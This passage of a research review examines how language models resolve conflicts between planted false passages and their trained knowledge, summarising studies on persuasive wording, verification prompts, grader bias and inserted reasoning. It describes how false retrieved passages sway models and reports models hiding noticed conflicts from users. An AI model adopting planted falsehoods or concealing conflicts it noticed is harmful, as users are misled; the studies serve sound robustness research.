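They also ran the 2021 name swap on the same PopQA questions and models. The models tended to keep their own answers even though they were instructed to use the passage. For example, one swapped passage named London as the capital of the USA but still listed the Washington Monument among its landmarks, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

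### Does coherence explain the difference?

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. After a swap, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, whereas a newly written passage is consistent throughout. Their comparison uses the same models and questions in both conditions, so differences between T5 and ChatGPT can't explain the result.

However, newly written passages differ from swapped ones in more than coherence. They also tend to repeat the false answer, add details that support it, and appeal to authorities such as a government website. The 2021 passages were mostly grammatical. Longpre and colleagues graded a sample and found that the swapped name fit grammatically in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the originals, so if incoherence was the problem, it came from the leftover clues.

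*Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) reports a broader test of 31 open-weight models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. The basic conflict was one bare sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. All 31 models followed the context more often when that sentence was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same kind of claim. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

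That agrees with the coherence account, but two other results from the same experiments complicate it. First, placing 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the bare sentence and the question raised following on Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%, although the added text didn't support the claim about Poland. The same filler reduced following on many Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models, by up to 39 points, so padding doesn't generally substitute for a good passage. Second, stating the bare sentence twice brought following to between 85% and 97% on every Pythia model. A fluent passage that keeps restating its claim may therefore work partly because of the repetition.

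There is also evidence that clumsy swaps do not always lead models to keep their original answers. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Si and colleagues that used the 2021 swapping method on models of the GPT-3 family. These models kept their original answers less often than T5 had. The 2024 paper itself found that models rarely kept a wrong answer when the passage was true.

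So the quality of the passage probably explains much of the difference between Xie and colleagues' two conditions, but it explains less of the difference between the 2021 and 2023 results. Unlike ChatGPT, T5 had undergone narrow fine-tuning that trained it to discount passages.

### The size of the error and the model's confidence

An absurd answer should reveal that a passage is false, just as leftover clues can. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real document that contained the answer, and altered the answer by varying degrees. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene) or replaced them with fictitious ones (Bilgorn Grevalle) or comical ones (Blob Lawnface).

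They separated the cases in which only the model's closed-book answer was right from those in which only the document was right. A model that always ignored its documents would answer every case in the first group correctly and every case in the second incorrectly.

| Model (2024) | False document: follows it | False document: keeps own correct answer | False document: other answer | True document, own answer wrong: follows it |
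|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

Elsewhere, the same paper reports that GPT-4o followed false documents 30.4% of the time. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but every model's figure in the second set is half its figure in the first, apparently because the second set is calculated over all items, including those where the document was true. The 60.8% figure is the one to compare with other studies of planted passages.

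All six models followed true documents much more often than false ones. Good judgment may explain some of this difference. But the false documents contradicted answers that the models had right, and on those questions the models probably had more knowledge of the subject and more confidence in their answers.

The larger the alteration, the less often the models followed it. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg closed-book, while the unaltered document gave the correct figure of 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the document was changed to 45, but returned to 20 mg when it was changed to 300. Its closed-book answer was wrong, yet it evidently had some idea of which doses are plausible, so a single closed-book answer doesn't show everything parametric memory contributes. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as GPT-4o accepting a speed-skating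 record that was ten times too slow.

Longpre and colleagues found a cruder version of this effect in 2021. When the program replaced a number or date with a person, place or organisation, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions it had seen in training.

Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its closed-book answer, for the three models that disclose token probabilities. Higher confidence went with less following of the false passage, but the effect was moderate. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence was associated with a fall in following of 1 point in the weakest case and 4.5 points in the strongest.

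Still, confidence carries information that the models were not using. Wu and colleagues ranked the confidence of each answer given with a document among all such answers, did the same for the closed-book answers, and chose whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept its own wrong answer on 8.5% of all items, up from 2.1%.

### Susceptibility and persuasion scores

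Counting answers misses changes in probability that leave the model's top answer the same. For example, a passage might raise the probability of a false answer from 1% to 45% while the model's own answer remains more likely. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) proposed two scores that use the probabilities of all the answers.

Take a question *q* about some person or thing, and a fixed set of passages that one might put before it. The *persuasion score* belongs to a passage *c*:

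ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. p(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* after the passage, and p(*a* | *q*) is the average of that probability over all the passages in the set. A passage scores zero if the two probabilities are equal for every answer.

The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question, and so to the person or thing it asks about. It is the average persuasion score over the whole set:

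χ(*q*) = E[ψ(*C*, *q*)] = H(*A* | *q*) − H(*A* | *C*, *q*)

*C* is a passage drawn from the set, *A* is the model's answer, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The right-hand side is how much less uncertain the answer becomes once one knows which passage the model read. This reduction is the mutual information between passage and answer.

Suppose the set has two equally likely passages, one giving London as the capital of France and the other Rome. A model that always follows the passage will answer London half the time and Rome the other half. Each passage then has a persuasion score of 1 bit, and the question has a susceptibility of 1 bit. A model that always answers Paris scores 0 on both measures. One that follows the passage half the time and otherwise answers Paris scores 0.5 bits on both.

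The scores avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but they measure how far a passage shifts the model's answer, not whether the model adopts the passage's claim. A passage that confuses a model into giving some third answer therefore counts as persuasive. The scores also depend on which passages are in the set, so they can't be compared between studies that used different sets. A question about an unfamiliar person may also score as highly susceptible even though the model had no stored answer to overturn.

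### Well-known facts and larger models

*Memory vs. Context?* tested whether models are more likely to keep to facts that appeared often in their training data, using the capitals of 218 countries. It estimated how often each country appeared in training from how common its name is in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered capital was given clearly more often for countries with common names than for those with rare ones. The effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters. Perhaps Qwen3's training data is large enough that even obscure capitals appear often. Or the frequency of names in ordinary text may not match their frequency in Qwen3's training data, which nobody outside the company can check.

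Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the models and types of fact, partly because small models had memorized fewer facts. Longpre and colleagues had found the same trend in T5, where the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. But the trend does not hold for every model family. According to Kortukov and colleagues, the 2023 study of GPT-3 models found that larger models changed their answers more readily.

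The effect of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also depends on the model family. In *Memory vs. Context?*, post-training made Ministral 3's Instruct models give the remembered answer 21 points more often, but made Qwen3 models give it 13 points less often.

### How the claim is worded

Most planted passages state their false claim flatly, which people seldom do in conversation. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. For example, they attributed the claim that London is the capital of France to the World Factbook in one version and to somebody's brother in another. Other versions said that London is *definitely* the capital or that it *might* be, and one was worded for small children.

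The study covered 16 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. After reading a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France, the model was asked separately whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. To guard against sycophancy, the study counted a model as following the claim only if it said no to Paris and yes to London. It excluded any fact for which the model had not answered both questions correctly without the claim in its context. The reported rate includes only answers that follow the claim or keep the original fact, so it corresponds to one minus the memorization ratio.

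Averaged over the models, six wordings ranked significantly higher than chance: child-directed speech, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Weak claims, questions, reports of someone's belief and counterfactuals ranked significantly lower.

Some of these results only show that the model read the sentence correctly. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't commit the speaker to anything about France, so a model that still answers Paris has understood it. The high rank of suppositions is more telling, because "Suppose London is the capital of France" doesn't assert that it is. It is a request to answer as if it were, and a model that then says yes to London has followed the request, so the paper's term "persuasion" is too strong.

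Du and colleagues also found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false passage less often. The researchers tested each model only on facts it knew, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the size effect. Qwen3's instruction-tuned models followed the passage at a high and fairly steady rate at every size. Post-training usually made models follow the passage less often, but it made Qwen3 8B follow it more often, consistent with the result for that family in *Memory vs. Context?*.

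### How much other text there is

A planted passage is usually shown to the model alone, but a retrieved one may be surrounded by thousands of words. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) placed the relevant passage in increasing amounts of irrelevant text. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on 300 examples for which the model's closed-book answer never varied. As the context grew, the models gave their closed-book answer more often, even though the passage contradicting it was still in the context. The trend was stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle longer contexts.

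The passages came from *Who's Who* (2024), a collection of Wikipedia texts about different people or things that share a name. They were therefore not false, and a model that keeps its answer may be right about a different namesake. This makes the level of retention hard to interpret, but shared names don't explain why retention rises with length, because the passage is the same at every length.

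More likely, the model finds the passage less reliably and falls back on memory. Fu and colleagues also tried STRING, a technique that changes how a model represents the positions of words so that it can make better use of distant text. STRING helped the models answer from the context. But when all of the text was irrelevant, it made them take wrong answers from the text instead of giving the correct ones they remembered. Whether a model keeps its remembered answer in a long context may therefore depend more on how well it reads the context than on how firmly it holds the answer.

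Distance from the question is not the only factor that affects whether a model follows a false sentence. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Pythia 2.8B followed the false sentence 92.5% of the time when it came before 128 tokens of plant biology, but only 40.7% of the time when it came after them, right before the question.

### Following without accepting the claim

A passage can affect a model's answer merely by mentioning another one. In another variation, *Memory vs. Context?* negated the planted sentence to state that the capital of Poland was *not* London. Pythia 160M still preferred London about as often, so it would be odd to describe it as having accepted the original claim. Pythia 12B's preference for London fell by 42 points.

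How often a model follows the retrieved text can also depend on the prompt's instructions. GPT-4 followed the text less often when Wu and colleagues asked it to apply its own reasonable judgment than when they told it to rely strictly on the text.

Even the form of the question can decide the outcome. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Qwen3 14B never gave the remembered capital when the false sentence came before an ordinary question. With the same false sentence, it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time when it had to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…". Either result alone would give a misleading picture of how well the model resists false statements. The paper's models received raw text without their usual chat format, so the exact figures may not carry over to normal use. The largest had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of December 2026.

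This design works well for comparing conditions. Wu and colleagues vary the degree of error in the passage while keeping the model, question and instruction fixed, so any difference in how often the model follows the passage must come from the passage. A context-following rate quoted by itself, as if it were a trait of the model, lacks this control.

These experiments also need a closed-book check, in which the model answers without the false passage. In *Memory vs. Context?*, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author of a book 0% of the time in this check. The smaller models also almost never gave the right author when a false sentence named somebody else, but this doesn't show that they favored the context over memory. For capitals and official languages, models above 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time without the false sentence,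 so adding it usually did create a conflict with what they had memorized.

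## Experiments that change only the instruction or the conversation

A model that gives the answer in a planted passage may have adopted the claim or may only be following the prompt. Experimenters can test this by keeping the question and passage fixed and changing only the surrounding text. If the model gives its closed-book answer under a different instruction, it can still produce that answer with the passage in its context. It is harder to tell whether the model believes that answer, because it has usually been instructed to give it.

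### One false sentence in five prompts

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 450 PopQA questions to five models, mostly about who directed or wrote something. After recording each closed-book answer, the study drew a wrong answer of the same type at random and stated it in one flat sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". (Gus Trikonis directed the film.) Each model then met the sentence in five settings:

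1. **Alone.** The false sentence comes first, then the question.
2. **Reminder.** The same message also tells the model what it answered before.
3. **Conversation.** The question and the closed-book answer appear as earlier turns. The user then announces that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and asks again.
4. **Document only.** The prompt tells the model to use nothing but the document.
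5. **Own knowledge.** The prompt warns that the document may contain errors and tells the model to use its own knowledge instead.

The last two settings used 100 of the 450 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the false sentence.

| Model | Alone | Reminder | Conversation | Document only | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
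| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the instruction made far more difference than the conversation did. This was clearest for Gemini, which followed the false sentence almost every time in the first three settings but mostly stopped when told to use its own knowledge.

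The last two columns leave out answers that matched neither the false sentence nor the remembered answer, but these can be counted from a breakdown of all 100 questions elsewhere in the paper. Under the own-knowledge instruction, Claude gave the false answer on 5 questions, the remembered one on 61 and neither on 34. For Gemini the counts were 6, 45 and 49, and for DeepSeek 63, 26 and 11. The instruction mostly stopped Claude and Gemini from following the false sentence, but they often gave a hedge or a third answer instead of the remembered one. This is unsurprising because the study kept questions that the models could not answer, and closed-book accuracy ranged from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5.

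DeepSeek followed the false sentence less often in the conversation than under the own-knowledge instruction, but it also kept its own answer less often, on about 21% of questions compared with 26%. A quarter of its answers in the conversation matched neither source, so the lower rate of following the false sentence doesn't show that its earlier answer protected it better than the instruction did.

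### What the model's earlier answer adds

Jeripity Venkata interprets the lower rates in the conversation as competition between the document and the model's trained knowledge, which the one-message reminder had failed to trigger. But the model's earlier answer is also part of the context, and Armstrong found that such text shifts the next answer even when the experimenter has chosen it. The false sentence in the conversation therefore competes with both parametric memory and the earlier answer. Also, only the conversation includes a statement that a new source disagrees.

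One could separate these influences by keeping the rest of the conversation fixed and varying what appears in the model's turn. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used this design with models including Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Before its second answer, a model saw its first answer, did not see it, or saw a wrong answer in its place. If a model sticks to the substituted answer as firmly as to its own, the displayed text explains its resistance to change.

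Memory probably did contribute to the results in the conversation, because the models followed the false sentence much more often when the subject was obscure. Claude followed it on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of questions about the most-viewed third. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 94.6% and 71.0%. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but its table assigns that figure to the obscure ones.) If the earlier answer mattered only as text, fame should have made no difference, unless the models' first answers about obscure subjects were often too hedged to conflict much with the false sentence.

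Some of the false sentences were also easier to reject than others. Random selection produced one that named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived about 3,800 years ago, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad* to John Farrow, a film director who died decades before the series was made. Jeripity Venkata inspected 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false sentence when it appeared alone. A minority involved sentences this implausible, and in most of the 60, Llama's closed-book answer had been correct.

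### Similar reasoning, opposite answers

If a passage replaced what a model knew, the model's reasoning should change along with its answer. A second study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), tested this on 200 questions with GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tested the last two with their thinking modes on and off. All the models had to reason step by step before answering.

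In 71 cases on the obscure questions, a model gave one answer in the conversation and the opposite answer under the own-knowledge instruction. The study removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the false sentence called a politician. Under both prompts, Claude recalled that Seki is a Japanese astronomer who helped discover Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and teaches guitar. Under the own-knowledge instruction, it then rejected the false claim. In the conversation, it went along with the document by allowing that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, even though it could still recall the astronomer.

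The scores alone are weaker evidence than this example, because two texts about the same person will resemble each other, and the word "not" may barely change a similarity score of this kind. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning did change with its answer, though the study had only 12 such pairs for it.

### A prompt to check the passage

Jeripity Venkata suggests that developers could protect a system by telling the model to verify claims against its own knowledge. Whether this works may depend on the prompt's other instructions. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested a prompt that tells the model to check claims but also to give the passage priority. On older events, this prompt made every model they tested more likely to adopt false answers.

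They used 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length: a true one, a false one that supports a planted answer, and one that lacks the answer. Every model also answered closed-book. The two main prompts were:

- **Baseline.** Use both the passage and your own knowledge. If they contradict each other, give the answer you believe is correct.
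- **Verify.** First check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy. Use it as the primary basis for the answer, and use your own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions. If the passage fails the check, decline to answer.

One question was whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra closed-book, and again under Baseline with a passage that falsely named Julian Castro as the nominee. Under Verify, with the same passage, it answered Castro.

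The older events in the table date from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The newer events date from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly closed-book.

| Model | Older events: planted answers adopted, Baseline → Verify | Change on known questions | Change on unknown questions | Newer events, Baseline → Verify |
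|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | +16.4 points | +0.3 | 93.4% → 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | +12.3 | −0.9 | 88.8% → 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | +14.9 | +1.5 | 94.1% → 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | +37.3 | +13.9 | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | +60.4 | +41.1 | 80.5% → 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | – | – | 71.6% → 60.9% |

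On the older events, the planted answers newly adopted under Verify mostly replaced correct ones. Of the 599 questions on which GPT-5.1 newly adopted the planted answer, it had answered 552 correctly under Baseline with the same false passage in context. For o4-mini, the figure was 707 of 976. On unknown questions, at least two of the first three models, DeepSeek and Llama, already adopted more than 90% of planted answers under Baseline. That left little room for an increase, so the small changes for the first three models on these questions do not show that they resisted Verify.

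The models knew little about the newer events, with closed-book accuracy between 1.3% and 10.0%. On these events, only o4-mini adopted more planted answers under Verify. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek adopted fewer, though not because they recalled the correct answers. Claude stopped giving the planted answer on 247 questions and declined to answer 243 of them.

To find out which part of Verify caused the increase, Lai and Huang ran more prompts on the 902 newest questions. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption in all five models tested, for instance from 82.3% to 97.3% in o4-mini and from 90.7% to 96.7% in Llama. Adding the check, as Verify does, lowered the rates to 95.6% and 79.2%, so the net effect of Verify was an increase in o4-mini and a decrease in Llama. The prompts also differ in wording and in when they allow the model to decline, so the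 comparison only roughly isolates the two parts.

The check was also poor at recognizing true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages on the older events fell from 92.3% under Baseline to 62.5% under Verify, almost entirely because it declined to answer. When a question asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021, o4-mini gave the false passage's answer, "Freedom First Caucus", but declined to answer when given the true passage.

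Differences between the passages may partly explain this. On the newer events, which the models could hardly know about, GPT-5.1 under Baseline gave the false passage's answer 92.0% of the time and the true passage's answer 86.9%. Every other model except o4-mini and Claude showed a gap in the same direction. The models' prior knowledge cannot explain this gap, so the false passages probably state their answers more plainly. A check for sufficient evidence would then favor the false passages.

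### Getting displaced answers back

A third prompt, Adversarial-Aware, warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to prioritize its own knowledge. Lai and Huang tested each model on the older questions it had answered correctly under Baseline but with the planted answer under Verify. GPT-5.1 returned to the correct answer on 546 of 552 questions, and o4-mini on 611 of 707. The other three models did so on between 82.5% and 94.7% of their questions.

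These rates are high partly because they cover only questions on which the model had already kept its answer once despite the same false passage, under a prompt that asked for what it believed. The results were more modest across all the questions that each model had answered correctly closed-book. The Adversarial-Aware prompt told models to trust what they knew and to treat contradictions as probable errors in the passage, but GPT-5.1 still adopted the planted answer on 12.9% of these questions, Llama on 47.8% and GPT-4.1 Mini on 53.5%.

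Changing the order in which a model consults the two sources did not help much either. Another prompt told o4-mini to work out its own answer before reading the passage, and to keep that answer if the two disagreed. On the 902 newest questions, o4-mini adopted 84.1% of planted answers, slightly more than with the Baseline prompt. The Adversarial-Aware prompt lowered the rate to 75.2%, but it also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

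### Tasks that call for the passage, memory or both

An instruction about which source to trust usually comes with a task, and the right response to a conflict depends on the task. Sun and colleagues compared tasks using the questions that had passed their belief filter. In four of the tasks, the model gets a single passage and has to copy out the sentence that answers the question, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own belief alone, or combine the two. The passage may agree with the model's belief, contradict it plausibly or contradict it absurdly. The plausible contradictions come from real documents. GPT-4o wrote the absurd ones, which might, for example, attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

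Conflict hardly affected the copying task. In the passage-only task, all the models did worse when the passage contradicted their own answer, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Jeripity Venkata found 100% context-following under a similar instruction, but the false sentences in that study were usually believable, and the models did not have to choose from a list of options that included their own answer.

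In the own-belief task, GPT-5.2 chose its supposed belief 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. All three conditions used the same instruction, which told the model to ignore everything it had been given. If GPT-5.2 had obeyed that instruction, the plausibility of the passage would not have affected its choices.

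GPT-5.5 did far better when Jeripity Venkata instructed it to answer from its own knowledge, giving the false answer only 6.1% of the time. It is a later model, but the difference in materials probably matters too. A real document is more persuasive than a single bare sentence, and Sun and colleagues used questions on which real sources disagree, so the model may have only a weak preference for one answer.

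The models did worst when the prompt required them to use both their own knowledge and the passage and to list every correct choice. With this prompt, a full answer to a plausible contradiction named both options. Mistral 7B and two OLMo2 models never named both, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 0.5% of the time. A single answer from these models is therefore poor evidence that they had rejected the alternative.

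When a plausible passage included an explanation of why its answer was right, Mistral 7B's score rose from 28.5% to 42.2% in the passage-only task but fell from 18.4% to 6.4% in the own-belief task. Stronger wording in the instruction did not reliably raise scores. With phrases such as "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", Mistral 7B's average score rose slightly, but OLMo2 7B's fell from 45.2% under the mildest wording to 30.8%.

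### Models that grade answers

Grading is one task in which a model should set its own knowledge aside. Researchers often give a model a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and ask whether the candidate matches the reference. If the reference contradicts the model's own knowledge, the result is a context-memory conflict.

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer was also yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the grading prompt included an instruction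 not to check facts.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with 13 graders. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, then asked each grader to judge one candidate answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. On school science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so a grader that scores as low as Llama did must be rejecting candidates that match the reference and accepting some that contradict it but are true.

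The graders could do the task with a wrong reference. When Lee and colleagues chose one that matched the grader's own mistaken answer, accuracy was nearly the same as with the original reference. Better prompts helped only partly. A more explicit instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

Results for newer models suggest that greater capability reduces the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, the version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Size alone did not help, but the strongest grader tested followed the reference almost every time. By contrast, Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem, and Sun and colleagues suspect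 that it may make the problem worse.

Grader bias can also distort research on knowledge conflicts, because models grade many of the experiments. In *FutureBench*, Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the answers. The risk is smaller there because the reference answers are true, and GPT-5.1 agreed with 92.0% of the grades in a sample of 200, but no person checked the grades.

### Asking for the model's own answer with the passage in view

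Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, prompt the model to state the passage's answer, state the answer from its own knowledge, compare the two, find the claim that causes any conflict, and then choose a final answer. They tested this five-step prompt on 2,250 questions whose passages Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered. Gemini's accuracy was 63.0% with an ordinary prompt to answer from the passage, 73.5% with a plain instruction to override the passage where it conflicts with established facts, and 78.1% with the five-step prompt.

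The model gives its "own answer" in the second step after reading the passage *c* and writing down its answer, so this is a version of *f*(*q*, *c*) under a different instruction rather than the closed-book answer *f*(*q*). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not independent of the context. A model with no stored answer may repeat the passage's, and the comparison in the third step will then find no conflict. A model may also make up a contrasting answer because the prompt suggests a disagreement. Checking the "own answer" would require asking each question separately with no passage and measuring how often the two answers match.

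The five steps may also have helped Gemini read altered passages, as well as recall facts. With no passage, it answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly, 33 points fewer than with the five steps. Chen and colleagues think that many altered passages still contained enough evidence for the right answer. But the steps made Gemini worse at using sound passages, on which its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%.

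A model may also state an answer as its own in its reasoning without relying on it for the final answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting into the reasoning a statement that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, so their final answers may not have depended much on their written reasoning. Gemini's drop does not clearly show that it relied on its reasoning, because the inserted statement works partly as an instruction to follow the context.

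### Belief or a second instruction

Reading a passage doesn't change a model's weights, so the answer it learned in training should still be recoverable. These experiments show that the model can often give that answer even while the contradicting passage is in its context. Consistent with this, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that adjusting a single direction in a model's internal activity shifts its answers between the passage and memory.

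GPT-5.5 may be merely following instructions, since it gives the false answer every time under one instruction and the remembered answer under another. A model that believed neither answer would do the same if it could tell which one each prompt called for. Knowledge-first prompts make it even harder to infer belief because they state that a contradicting passage is probably wrong, which a model that believed its remembered answer would have to judge for itself.

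Still, obedience alone cannot explain several of the results. Under the own-knowledge instruction, DeepSeek followed the false sentence on 76.5% of the questions about obscure subjects and 39.4% of those about famous ones. The instruction was the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the facts or from how well the model had learned them.

Models also followed the knowledge-first prompt selectively rather than ignoring every passage. GPT-5.1 correctly answered only 78% of the older *FutureBench* questions closed-book, but about 92% with true passages under both Baseline and Adversarial-Aware. It must therefore have taken some answers from passages it had been told to distrust, mostly where it had no correct answer of its own.

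Answers that persist despite a contrary instruction are even stronger evidence of what a model knows. GPT-4o was explicitly told to grade by the reference but often graded by its own knowledge instead. No instruction asked for that knowledge, so instruction-following cannot explain why GPT-4o used it. GPT-5, which followed the reference, may have held the same knowledge just as firmly and simply be better at following instructions. Retention is therefore a poor way to compare the beliefs of models that differ in how well they follow instructions.

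A recovered answer also doesn't show that the model was aware of a conflict while it followed the passage. Lai and Huang retested o4-mini on 31 questions about newer events. It had answered these correctly both closed-book and under Baseline but had adopted the planted answer under Verify. They asked it to say what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It gave the planted answer again in 27 cases, and its responses did not mention its earlier answer or any conflict.

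*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, show awareness that a document conflicts with what they know. It used only questions that every model reliably answered correctly without a document, then supplied a document supporting a wrong answer and asked for a short justification. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. Most of the responses that followed the document didn't mention the conflict, but some, especially from Gemini and Qwen, mentioned it and gave the document's answer anyway. The responses that did both are the clearest examples of following a document without accepting it. Those that didn't mention the conflict are harder to interpret, because Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user would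 see.

The Baseline prompt in *FutureBench* probably gives the best evidence about belief because it constrains the answer least. It warns that the passage may be wrong but leaves the model to give whichever answer it believes. On questions about older events that a model had answered correctly closed-book, o4-mini adopted the planted answer 21.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 33.1% and GPT-4.1 Mini 74.1%. o4-mini therefore stood by most of its correct answers after reading a contradiction, while GPT-4.1 Mini abandoned most of its own.

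## Experiments with several passages that disagree

With one false passage in its context, a model can satisfy the prompt by repeating the text. If two passages disagree, the model instead has to choose between them, report both or decline to answer. If it chooses the answer it also gave closed-book, parametric memory may explain the choice, but the order, number or style of the passages may also explain it.

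### Balancing the two sides

Some experimenters retrieve real passages and change the answer in some of them. Others have a language model write a passage for each answer, or search the web for pages that argue each side of a yes/no question. All these methods can leave one side stronger, because an altered passage still contains clues to the original answer, and passages by different writers differ in more than their claims.

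An experimenter has to match the passages in style and in relevance to the question, and balance their number, length and order, before interpreting a model's preference among them as a belief. Relevance is probably the hardest to match, because search engines rank passages by it, and that ranking usually determines their order too.

Suppose each answer has one passage. Let *r*₁ be the share of questions on which the model gives its closed-book answer when the supporting passage comes first, and *r*₂ the share when that passage comes second, leaving out answers that match neither passage. Then

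tilt = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / 2 − 50%

order effect = *r*₁ − *r*₂

A model that always picks the first passage has an order effect of 100 points and no tilt, while one that always keeps its closed-book answer has no order effect and a tilt of 50 points.

Passages can differ in writer, source or format, and swapping their order does not control for these differences. The experimenter also has to swap which answer each writer, source or format supports. If the model still tends to favor its closed-book answer after both swaps, memory is the most likely explanation.

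### One hundred passages at once

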